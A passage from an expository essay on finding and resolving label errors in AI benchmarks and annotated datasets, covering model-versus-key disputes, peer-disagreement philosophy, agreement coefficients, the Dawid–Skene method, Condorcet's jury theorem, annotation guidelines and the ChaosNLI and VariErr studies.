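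The method can fail on a good trick question. Weak models guess and are sometimes right, while stronger ones all fall for the same tempting option, so stronger models match the label less often even though it is right. Land and Bikel suspect that this happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the method flagged 6 of 165 items. They assumed the labels were right because experts had written and checked the questions, so they counted all six flags as false alarms, but some of those labels may be wrong.

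The method cannot be used when every model gives the same answer, because there is no curve to fit. Yue and Vance studied this situation. Land and Bikel removed 27 items on which all the text-generating models contradicted the label, and inspected them by hand.

Land and Bikel also used the method in reverse, to look for models that match wrong labels suspiciously often. One model trained to rate responses matched 78% of the flagged labels, against 38% for comparable models. It may have learned from data that overlapped with the tests, although they could not check this.

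### Settling a dispute without another model's opinion

The 95% figure has a weakness. Nobody could review 20,000 items by hand, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for both sides. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out of the 114 barely changed the ranking, but this does not rule out a misconception shared by the strong models. If they share one, they would contradict a correct label and GPT-5.4 would agree with them.

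If a test's makers changed a label to match a model's mistaken answer, later models that made the same mistake would be marked correct. The key would gradually come to record the answers strong models give. To avoid this, the makers need evidence that doesn't depend on another model's answer.

When a model contradicts the key, a derivation is often the easiest way to tell which is right. Anyone who knows the formula can check each step of the argument about imports and GDP, whether a person or a model wrote it. The original documents can help too. For three statistics examinations, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly with the original examination materials. It confirmed two errors in the answer keys, both in a high-school examination. The other questions were hard, or depended on an image or on another question.

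Some disputes need an observation to settle them. If the question is whether a lesion is a melanoma, no argument about a photograph can replace a tissue examination. The comparison of networks with six experienced dermatologists suggested that the same picture can mislead both people and models.

A formal proof removes doubts about the reasoning, but Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, point out that a proof checker may correctly verify the wrong theorem. If someone translates "at most" as "at least", the proof will be valid but answer a different question.

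Expert review works best when the expert either solves the question without seeing any answer or sees both answers without knowing which one is from the key. Saldivar and Slivinski tried the second method with models as judges. Their system had approved 105 of its own answers to questions from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam, and nine of those answers contradicted the key. Four models judged each dispute twice, first with anonymous answers and then with the answers labelled by source. A verdict needed at least three votes.

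In both rounds the judges favoured the system on two questions and the key on one. They reached no consistent verdict on the other six. Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that knowing the source made little difference, but on two of the nine questions the judges reached a verdict either only when they knew the source or only when they didn't. They also report a "favorable" precision of 105 out of 105, which counts all nine disputed answers as correct. This is too generous, because the judges favoured the key on one of those questions in both rounds.

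The use of Bayes' rule above assumes that a mismatch means the model is wrong, the key is wrong, or both. The question itself may also be flawed, as the six unsettled disputes suggest. On a test whose makers have already removed most of the obvious errors, a flawed question may be more likely than a wrong model or a wrong key.

### How far should the author of a key yield?

Suppose someone who wrote an answer key learns that a strong model's answer contradicts one of her labels, which she has not yet rechecked. Philosophers have written a lot about a similar problem, disagreement between epistemic peers, who are people equally likely to be right about the disputed question.

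David Christensen's "Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News" (2007) uses his standard example, in which two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets \$43 and the other \$45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. The first friend can't dismiss the second by saying "the answer is \$43, so you made a mistake", because her calculation is in dispute and she needs a reason that doesn't depend on it.

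Adam Elga gives a general rule in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). When someone disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in such a disagreement. The person who wrote the key can calculate this probability with Bayes' rule. If 5% of her labels are wrong and the model is right 95% of the time, she and the model are about equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the model is right 98% of the time, her label is probably wrong.

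Elga supports the rule by asking what would happen if people favoured their own side. Someone could go through a hundred disputes with a model, decide each one in her own favour because the answer was hers, and conclude that she was a far better judge than the model, although nobody had checked any of the answers. People who read a benchmark score as a model's true accuracy favour the key in much the same way, since they count every mismatch against the model.

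Thomas Kelly objects in "Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence" (2010) that this leaves out the original evidence. If one friend added up the bill correctly and the other made a mistake, the numbers on the bill still support the first friend's answer. What each should believe depends on those numbers as well as on their disagreement. Defenders of Elga reply that the friend who made the mistake also feels that the numbers support her answer.

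Elga and Christensen seem right about the author before she rechecks the label, when she only remembers having been careful. Kelly's point becomes stronger once she has a new derivation that other people have checked. If the derivation supports her label, she can reasonably keep the label even when a dozen models disagree with it, particularly if she can also explain why they all made the same mistake.

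She can also be justified in yielding less if she has evidence the model lacked, such as the biopsy report, or if the model's answer is absurd. Christensen grants that a friend who says your share is \$450, more than the whole bill, gives you no reason to doubt your own answer of \$43.

An evaluator who becomes less confident in a label doesn't have to change the key. She can keep the label, mark it as disputed, and report scores with and without the question until someone settles the dispute. Of the 5,406 MMLU questions in Yue and Vance's study, six were unresolved, and excluding them would change a model's score by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

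## Turning many annotators' answers into one label

An evaluator who marks a label as disputed usually still has to put one answer in the key. Dataset makers have to do the same for thousands of items whose annotators disagree. They can take a majority vote, give more weight to better annotators, or have someone settle each dispute, which is called adjudication.

A majority vote is calculated the same way whether it estimates a right answer or decides the label when there is no right answer, as in the earlier example of five people rating a comment.

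Weighting annotators by skill requires a right answer, because skill means the probability of giving that answer. If there is no right answer, doubling an annotator's vote is just a choice about whose opinion should count more. Adjudication can be used whether or not there is a right answer, since an adjudicator may be finding the answer or choosing one.

Combining annotators' votes into one label also requires that the right answer, when there is one, be the same for everyone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tasks in which each item has one true label with tasks such as hate speech detection, in which the true label may differ between annotators. Combining votes in the second kind of task mixes answers to different questions.

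### Kappa and alpha

Before combining labels, dataset makers usually check how often the annotators agree. Suppose two annotators answer "yes" or "no" for 100 items:

| | Annotator 2: yes | Annotator 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: yes | 85 | 5 |
| Annotator 1: no | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 items, so raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them chose "yes" 90 times, and two people who answered at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

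$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82}\approx 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa is low here because "no" is rare. When almost every answer is "yes", annotators answering at random in the same proportions would still agree most of the time. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If the annotators had instead agreed on 45 "yes" and 45 "no", with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

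Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, point out that kappa tends to fall for very rare or very common conditions even if the observers' accuracy stays the same. For example, two annotators who are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently have a kappa of about 0.81 if half the right answers are "yes". If 95% are "yes", their kappa is about 0.45, and their expected counts almost exactly match those in the table.

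Still, the low kappa is a good reason to doubt the rare "no" labels. Each annotator chose "no" ten times, and the other agreed on only five of those items. For the two annotators who are right 95% of the time, half of their "no" labels would be wrong. If the dataset exists to find the rare cases, this error rate matters more than the 90% agreement. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing the two categories when planning a reliability study. This raises kappa, but the result then describes the balanced sample, not the data people will use.

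Kappa can also stay flat while annotators agree more. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people judged whether an AI customer-service agent had followed company policy in 120 conversations. They agreed on 65% of them, then met, settled on a clearer criterion, and independently judged all 120 again. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa went from 0.32 to 0.31. Both annotators now chose "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.49 to 0.63.

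Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels. It calculates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels pooled. For the 100 items in the table above, alpha is almost the same as kappa, but another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, is 0.88. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and note that nobody has established what value is good enough. Dataset makers would do better to publish the label counts as well as a coefficient.

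### The Dawid–Skene method

Agreement coefficients don't tell us which label to put in the key. For that, it helps to know how often each annotator is wrong.

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely for an item. An annotator who is right 90% of the time answers "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time answer "no". If their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4$$

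"Yes" has an 80% chance of being right, although the majority chose "no". Outvoting the stronger annotator would take six of the weaker ones.

We can use annotators' error rates to work out the right labels, but we need the right labels to calculate those rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both together, even when nobody knows a patient's true state. The procedure starts from unproved estimates and improves them, as with the early thermometers.

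Walter and Irwig give a good example. Three radiologists, here A, B and C, each examined chest X-rays of the same 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The procedure goes like this:

1. Guess the true labels. The majority vote finds thickening in 76 men.
2. Estimate each radiologist's error rates as if the guess were right. A missed 11 of the 76 (14%), B 19 (25%) and C 12 (16%). Among the other 1,616 men, A reported thickening in 23 (1.4%), B in 59 (3.7%) and C in 21 (1.3%).
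3. Use these rates to replace each guess with a probability. A man in whom only A saw thickening was a "no" in step 1. He now has about a 10% chance of having it.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting that man as a tenth of a case. A's miss rate rises from 14% to about 17%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In the end, the estimated miss rates are 24% for A, 36% for B and 25% for C. The probabilities in the last column follow from Walter and Irwig's final estimates:

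| Who saw thickening | Men | Majority label | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 | No | 0.1% |
| B only | 59 | No | 6% |
| A only | 23 | No | 27% |
| C only | 21 | No | 27% |
| A and B | 12 | Yes | 95% |
| B and C | 11 | Yes | 95% |
| A and C | 19 | Yes | 99% |
| All three | 34 | Yes | over 99.9% |

The method's labels always match the majority vote here, because the three radiologists do not differ enough. But it does distinguish a nearly certain "no" from one that has a 27% chance of being wrong. It also puts the number of men with thickening at about 91 instead of 76, though the margin of error includes both figures.

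In general, let $\pi_z$ be the share of items whose true label is $z$, and $\theta_{j,z,y}$ the probability that annotator $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $z$. Then

$$P(z\mid y_1,\dots,y_J)\;\propto\;\pi_z\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,z,y_j}$$

Because $\theta$ depends on the true label, the method can use answers from people who are wrong in a predictable way. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, had crowd workers choose the dictionary sense of 45 words, each in hundreds of sentences. When one worker chose sense 1 of the verb "help", the method often estimated that the true sense was sense 6, but his answers were still useful. Someone who answers "yes" to 90% of items whatever they contain adds no information, so the method gives those answers no weight.

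Without further assumptions, the method needs at least three annotators. Two annotators give four possible patterns of answers to a yes-or-no question, and so three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of items whose true answer is "yes". Three annotators give seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, which leaves no spare data to test the model's assumptions, but a fourth annotator provides some.

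Dawid–Skene can do substantially better than majority voting when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a simulation with twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2% of the true labels, while the majority vote and a reliability-weighted vote each recovered 81.2%. Without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's lead over the majority vote shrank to about three percentage points.

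### Error as departure from a consensus

The calculation uses the radiologists' answers but not the X-rays themselves. A radiologist's "error rate" is how often his answers differ from the labels inferred from all three radiologists' answers. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise define an annotator's accuracy as agreement with the inferred label.

B has the highest error rates, but Walter and Irwig don't conclude that he is the worst radiologist. He may have used different diagnostic criteria, or A and C may have made the same mistakes. We can't distinguish these possibilities using the counts alone.

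When most annotators share false beliefs, the method can rate the most accurate annotator as the least accurate. Suppose five people mark 100 statements as true or false. Ten of the statements are popular myths, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Four of the annotators believe all ten, and the fifth, a science teacher, believes none. Everyone is right about the other 90. The method will label the myths true and estimate that the four are right 100% of the time and the teacher 90% of the time. Her answers will therefore count for less on the next batch, even though she is the only one who made no mistakes.

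Adding annotators makes the inferred labels look more certain, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose 25 people, each right 70% of the time, split 16 to 9 on a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent, the odds for the majority's answer are $(7/3)^7$, or about 376 to 1, even though more than a third chose the other answer. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of their 45 words, at least 80% of the inferred labels had a probability above 99%, although trained annotators had often agreed poorly on the same words. These probabilities are reliable only if the workers' mistakes were independent.

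### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.6$, it is 65% for three voters, 85% for 25 and 98% for 101. If $p$ is below one half, the probability approaches 0, so the majority in a large group is almost sure to be wrong even if each voter is only slightly worse than chance.

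Independence here means that, once we fix the right answer, one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Independent voters should still often agree, because they are looking at the same item. Hard items break independence because they mislead many people at once. On one of the skin lesions shown to lay workers, only 9% of the workers were right. A majority vote of three workers chosen at random would have only about a 2% chance of labelling that lesion correctly, which is worse than asking one worker.

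The majority vote of the German dermatologists, with about 21 votes per image, matched the biopsy on 66% of the lesions. If their mistakes had been independent and every lesion equally hard, that result would imply that a typical dermatologist was right only about 54% of the time. It is much more likely that they were individually better than that but tended to misjudge the same lesions, in which case adding another 20 dermatologists would have changed little.

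Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a method that assumes judges err independently can keep making a fixed share of mistakes, however many judges there are. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes favour the wrong answer together. Their alternative method also estimates which judges tend to vote alike, and it did better than the standard methods on three real tasks with language models as judges. This can stop near-copies of one opinion from counting as several, but it can't detect a false belief that all the judges share, because the votes would look the same if the belief were true.

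### Adjudication meetings

Unlike a formula, a meeting lets annotators show each other evidence, such as a line in a transcript that one of them may have overlooked. In Im's study, two annotators answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 120 conversations. After their independent rounds, they still disagreed about 62 of the conversations, and with only two annotators there was no majority to follow. They went through all 80 disputed answers together and wrote a justification for each decision.

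At the meeting, the annotators also found that the guidelines didn't cover customers who confirmed a request and then ended the conversation before the agent carried it out. They decided that the agent should still have acted, and applied this to all seven such conversations. This at least partly amended the guidelines, rather than just correcting a misapplication of them.

An ordinary answer key doesn't record how each label was reached. A label corrected after someone reread the transcript looks the same as one based on a newly invented rule, and nobody can tell whether an annotator was persuaded or gave way. The two annotators were Im, who had designed the study, and a colleague at the same company. They were allowed to leave disputes unresolved but resolved all 80, which may reflect good evidence, deference or both.

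Im kept the original labels, so we can check how much the meeting mattered. The study compared four automatic ways of scoring the agent. Leaving out every adjudicated label changed their ranking on policy compliance, but not on the other two questions or overall, and Im sensibly declines to rank them on policy compliance.

Other teams let a senior person decide. In the study of eight pathologists, the most experienced one chose the label for the 72 lesions that had no majority. This is quick, but Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because that assumption biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Whenever the senior person is wrong, a junior colleague who was right is counted as wrong.

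Adjudication can also hide that an item has no single right answer. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they chose one label anyway because the next stage of the project required it. An adjudicator who is allowed to answer "no single label is right" is less likely to make a flawed item look ordinary.

### Agreement and validity

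Passonneau and Carpenter argue that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two annotators who are right 95% of the time can have a kappa of 0.45 when one category is rare. Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Two who always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions would have a kappa of 1, so agreement by itself is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

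The usual reply is that agreement is often the only evidence available, since a team that already had the right answer for every item wouldn't need annotators. The researchers in Harvey's interviews mostly understood that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but they felt they had to report agreement for others to accept their labels.

Disagreement between two annotators sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If every item has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. With ten disagreements in 100 items, their average accuracy can't be above 95%. But agreement sets no useful lower limit, because both could be wrong about every item they agree on.

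Inferring accuracy from agreement requires an added assumption. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions, 90% agreement means that each is right either about 95% or about 5% of the time. For photographs of cats, we can rule out 5%, and shared mistakes are probably rare, so agreement is good evidence that the labels are right. We know both of these things from experience with people and cats, not from the agreement itself. For photographs of moles, the biopsies show that the same inference fails.

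A team also usually has other evidence. It can check a small sample by a better method, even if that method is too expensive for the whole dataset. Harvey and colleagues describe other checks, such as asking people who know the relevant theory whether the categories fit it, or testing whether the data contain information they shouldn't. In some language tests, for instance, researchers could predict which annotator had produced an example. The reply is strongest for labels such as word senses, where no instrument can do better than competent speakers and their agreement partly determines what is correct.

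Annotators may be choosing between badly drawn categories. In 19% of Passonneau and Carpenter's cases for the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need", while the most popular choice among the crowd workers was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense the crowd workers preferred. More votes might have made the crowd's label look more certain, but they couldn't have shown whether the dictionary should have listed two senses.

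## Telling mistakes from legitimate variation

Badly drawn categories are only one reason why annotators choose different labels. A careless annotator, a vague instruction and a real difference of opinion can all produce the same pair of conflicting labels, so dataset makers need to find the cause of a disagreement before they can respond sensibly. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of annotation problems:

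- Error: an annotator did not follow the instructions. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found a reading test in which "Mass of the object" counts as a right answer to a question about motion and "The object's mass" counts as a wrong answer to the same question. At least one of those labels must be a slip. The remedy is to retrain annotators, give them feedback or discard their labels.
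- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the label. One team that labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts could not tell whether an exchange full of interruptions counted once or three times. The remedy is clearer instructions. This team chose to label longer passages and count each exchange once, to raise agreement, although that hid repetition that might have influenced a jury.
- Impossibility: the item does not contain enough information. Another team asked crowd workers how clear websites' terms of service were. If the team had stripped out the bold type and font sizes, the workers could not have judged how prominently a page displayed its main terms. The remedy is to restore the missing information or drop the item.
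- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or opinions. This affects even tasks that sound objective, such as judging the skin tone of a person in a photograph. Harvey and colleagues again suggest clearer instructions or better categories.
- Identity: the label came from the wrong kind of annotator. If a company wants to know which of two answers people prefer, a language model's preference is no substitute. The remedy is to remove such labels.

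Managers often treat low agreement between annotators as proof of careless work. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who rejected labels for this reason and refused to pay for them. This is unfair, and it doesn't solve the problem if the instructions are at fault, because the next group of annotators will disagree as well.

Two cheap checks can help. One is to let annotators answer "this item can't be labelled", which helps to separate impossible items from ambiguous instructions. The other is to have the same person label the same item again some weeks later, because an opinion will usually recur and a slip probably won't. Few researchers relabel items this way. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported it, according to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite. They also suggest relabelling as a way to tell ambiguity from subjectivity.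 That seems optimistic, because someone who has settled on one reading of a vague instruction may be as consistent as someone with a firm opinion.

### Two kinds of guidelines

Clearer instructions are the right remedy for subjectivity only if the dataset should contain a single view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset makers should decide in advance whether it should. Prescriptive guidelines define what the label means, and annotators apply that definition even if they disagree with it. A social media company needs such labels to train a system that enforces its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own judgement, which suits a researcher studying how opinions about hateful language vary.

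Suppose two annotators label the post "Another woman driver blocking the whole street". Ana marks it as hateful and Ben does not.

| Guidelines | What the conflict means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive, and they count demeaning stereotypes as hateful | Ben made a mistake | Correct his label |
| Prescriptive, but they do not mention stereotypes | The rules have a gap | Extend the rules, then label the post again |
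| Descriptive | Ana and Ben have different opinions | Keep both labels |

Ben can still make a mistake under descriptive guidelines. He might press the wrong button, or report what he thinks most people would say when asked for his own view. Such mistakes are harder to find, because there is no rule to check his label against and he may be the only person who knows what he meant. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and add that under descriptive guidelines, agreement between annotators measures at best how subjective the task is, not how good the labels are.

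Researchers tested the effect of guidelines on 60 crowd workers in three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to say whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group.

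| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group, which was given the short definition, agreed no more than the people asked for their personal feelings, probably because they used their own views to decide what counted as "abusive". With the detailed guidelines, people who would otherwise have disagreed mostly gave the same labels. This is good evidence that they could apply a shared rule, but it doesn't show that the rule captures what hate speech is.

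The two kinds of guidelines also support different conclusions about accuracy. In the prescriptive group, two annotators disagreed about a post 6.3% of the time on average. If the guidelines settle every post, at least 3% of the group's labels must be mistakes. This calculation does not apply to the descriptive group, where it would give 13%, because two people who report different feelings can both be right.

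Even makers of prescriptive datasets often can't tell a mistake from a gap in the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom record which guideline they relied on for each label. If Ben had noted "rule 4, jokes", a reviewer could read rule 4 and see whether he had misapplied it. If he could not name a rule, that would suggest a gap. The paper recommends storing the relevant guidelines with each label, which seems worth the effort for any dataset presented as following a policy.

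### When a matter of logic divides people

Researchers have studied the difference between mistakes and legitimate variation most closely in natural language inference. Annotators assume that one text, the premise, is true and decide whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The task looks like logic, so one might expect every item to have one right answer and every disagreement to be a mistake.

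Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement was mere carelessness by collecting about 50 judgements for each of nearly 500 items. If it were, a clear favourite should have emerged as the ratings accumulated, but often none did. Changing how much context the raters saw did not remove the disagreements either.

A year later, a larger study made it possible to see what individual items looked like. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, created ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each item. For language inference, they chose about 3,100 items on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed. Two of them show how differently a three-to-two vote can turn out:

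- The premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The earlier vote was three to two for entailment. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral.
- The premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The earlier vote was also three to two for entailment. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

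In the first case, the earlier majority was probably an accident of asking only five people. In the second, more votes did not resolve the disagreement. The majority label changed on 25% of the re-labelled items from one source dataset and 32% from the other, so system scores based on the old majorities partly reflected chance.

Nie and colleagues screened for careless workers with easy items, on which more than 95% of earlier workers had given the same answer, and blocked people who got too many of these wrong. They could not screen by disagreement on the other items, because that was what they wanted to measure. The workers who passed still matched the expected answer on only about 92% of the easy items. Slips alone could therefore explain a minority of seven or eight in 100, such as the seven people who chose entailment for the woman with headphones, but not the 50-50 split over the parachute.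 For minorities of intermediate size, we can't tell from the counts how many people slipped and how many had a reason for their answer.

### VariErr: asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell mistakes from legitimate variation by collecting annotators' reasons for their labels. Four annotators (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers) relabeled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label but had to write a one-sentence reason for each, and they wrote 1,933 reasons in total.

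At least a month later (about two months, according to Chew and colleagues), the same four people saw all the reasons given for each item, including their own, without names attached. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the annotators who chose it later endorsed their own reason for it. Some of the errors are obvious. One annotator labeled an item about Jesuit missionaries in Asia as entailment because "the speaker does not understand", though neither text has a speaker. The reason was probably meant for another item, and all four annotators, including the one who wrote it, rejected it.

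Another item was less clear-cut. The premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as \$5. The annotators' reasons fared as follows:

| Label | Reason | Did its author endorse it later? | Endorsed by the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (two annotators) | The premise gives no highest price | Yes, both | All three, for each |
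| Contradiction | The premise gives 5 or 6 cents, not \$5 | No | Two |
| Entailment | \$5 for a piece of newspaper | No | None |

Under the study's criterion, the label "contradiction" is an error because the annotator who assigned it later withdrew it. If the criterion were the other annotators' opinion, the label would be legitimate.

Overall, the four annotators later endorsed 89% of their own reasons. They had given 878 labels to the 500 items, counting each label once per item however many people chose it. Of these, 749 were kept and 129 (15%) were errors. The remaining labels average 1.5 per item, so removing mistakes reduced the variation but left much of it. The annotators gave up only 6% of neutral labels, compared with 20% of entailment labels and 25% of contradiction labels. Neutral is probably easier to defend because an annotator only has to point to something the premise leaves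 open.

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that the annotators who gave them stood by, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only the labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The higher figure is not evidence that the other annotators were better judges, because people tend to reject reasons for labels they disagree with, and removing the labels they reject will raise agreement whether or not they are right.

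The study also tested whether unpopular labels are usually mistakes. The researchers ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, the annotators who had assigned them later judged only 35 to be errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Ranking the labels by endorsements from the other three annotators found more errors, with 47 in the lowest hundred, and GPT-4, the best model they tried, found 46. A rare label is therefore more likely than a common one to be a mistake, but most of the rare labels still had the support of an annotator who had assigned them.

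### One truth or several?

In Chew and colleagues' model of labelling, the chance of a mistake depends on the item, the annotator and the moment. In simplified form, when annotator $j$ labels item $i$ on occasion $t$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})}=\beta_i+\rho_j+\sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, $\rho_j$ is the annotator's general tendency to make mistakes, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is momentary noise, such as tiredness or distraction. An error might mean two things:

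- With one shared truth, item $i$ has a right label $\mu_i$ for everybody, and an error is a departure from it.
- With individual truths, the right label for annotator $j$ is $\mu_{ij}=\mu_i+\delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ stands for a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. An error is a departure from one's own considered view.

Like Dawid–Skene, the first version infers the right label from the annotators' own answers.

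Chew and colleagues applied both versions to the VariErr data. They took the shared truth to be the label whose reasons received the most endorsements in the second round, and classed an item as ambiguous if the annotators had endorsed reasons for more than one label. The odds of an error were 9.05 times as high on ambiguous items as on the others. In terms of probability, they estimated that a typical annotator's label was wrong about 6% of the time on an unambiguous item and about 35% on an ambiguous one. Measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and the number of shared words, predicted almost nothing once the model included ambiguity.

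This result is much less informative than it looks, because both "ambiguous" and "error" are defined from the same second-round judgements. Suppose two annotators choose neutral, two choose contradiction, and all four stand by their reasons. By definition, the item is ambiguous and two annotators' labels are errors, since only one label can be the shared truth. An annotator who gave an item two labels must have made at least one error. Much of the ninefold difference follows from these definitions. To know how much is left, we would need a measure of ambiguity from other people or from the text alone. Chew and colleagues say that ambiguity comes from the annotations and that including it does not imply that it causes errors. But they also call it the dominant source of item-level error, which is more than this analysis can support.

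The estimate of momentary noise has a different problem: measuring it requires the same person to label the same item at least twice, and nobody did that. The two "trials" in the analysis are two scores for a single label. The first depends on whether the label matches the shared truth, and the second also depends on whether the reason given made sense. Under the second, a label that differs from the shared truth does not count as an error if the reason made no sense. Differences between the two trials therefore reflect the scoring rules, not tiredness or distraction.

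With individual truths, an error is a label whose reason the annotator later rejected. Under this definition the effect of ambiguity reverses, and the odds of an error on ambiguous items were 0.68 times the odds on the others. Chew and colleagues infer that annotators found their own decisions on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. They may be right, but the definitions again contribute to the result. When an annotator stands by an unusual label, this helps make the item count as ambiguous. If the annotator had rejected the reason, the item might have counted as unambiguous.

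This version also showed large differences between annotators and almost none between items. It estimated that an annotator one standard deviation above the average would reject about 21% of their own reasons, compared with about 2% for an annotator one standard deviation below. Some annotators may have labelled more carelessly in the first round or been stricter in the second, but neither would show that the truth differed between annotators.

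To find out which version fits a task better, Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic that does not require anyone to choose a right label. It models the chance that one person accepts another's reason, and estimates how much this varies with four things:

| Source of variation | Variance | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 | Some people accept reasons more readily than others |
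| The item | 0.94 | Reasons for some items convince few people |
| The pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | Certain people accept each other's reasoning |
| The author | 0.02 | Some people write less convincing reasons |

If there is one shared truth, variation between items should be much larger than variation between authors, judges or pairings. If truths are individual, variation between authors and between pairings should be much larger than variation between items. The VariErr data fit neither pattern. Judges varied slightly more than items, which counts against a single truth. But items varied about four times as much as pairings and far more than authors, which counts against individual truths.

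Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that individual truths describe the task better, mainly because of the differences between judges and between pairings. This evidence seems thin. A lenient judge and a strict one can agree completely about which label is best, so the largest of the four figures is weak evidence that people see different truths. The pairings are more relevant, but in four of the 16, a person is judging their own reasons. If people are kinder to their own reasons than to other people's, that alone would produce some variation between pairings. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much annotators vary is also very uncertain.

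The researchers acknowledge some of these limits, noting that two people may accept each other's reasoning because they have the same bad habit, such as relying too much on word overlap, or because they trained on the same examples. They also expect most tasks to mix items that confuse everybody with items that people read differently but consistently. The VariErr figures look like such a mixture. The diagnostic would be more informative with several dozen annotators, real repeat labelling and separate treatment of people's judgements of themselves.

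### Consistent or correct?

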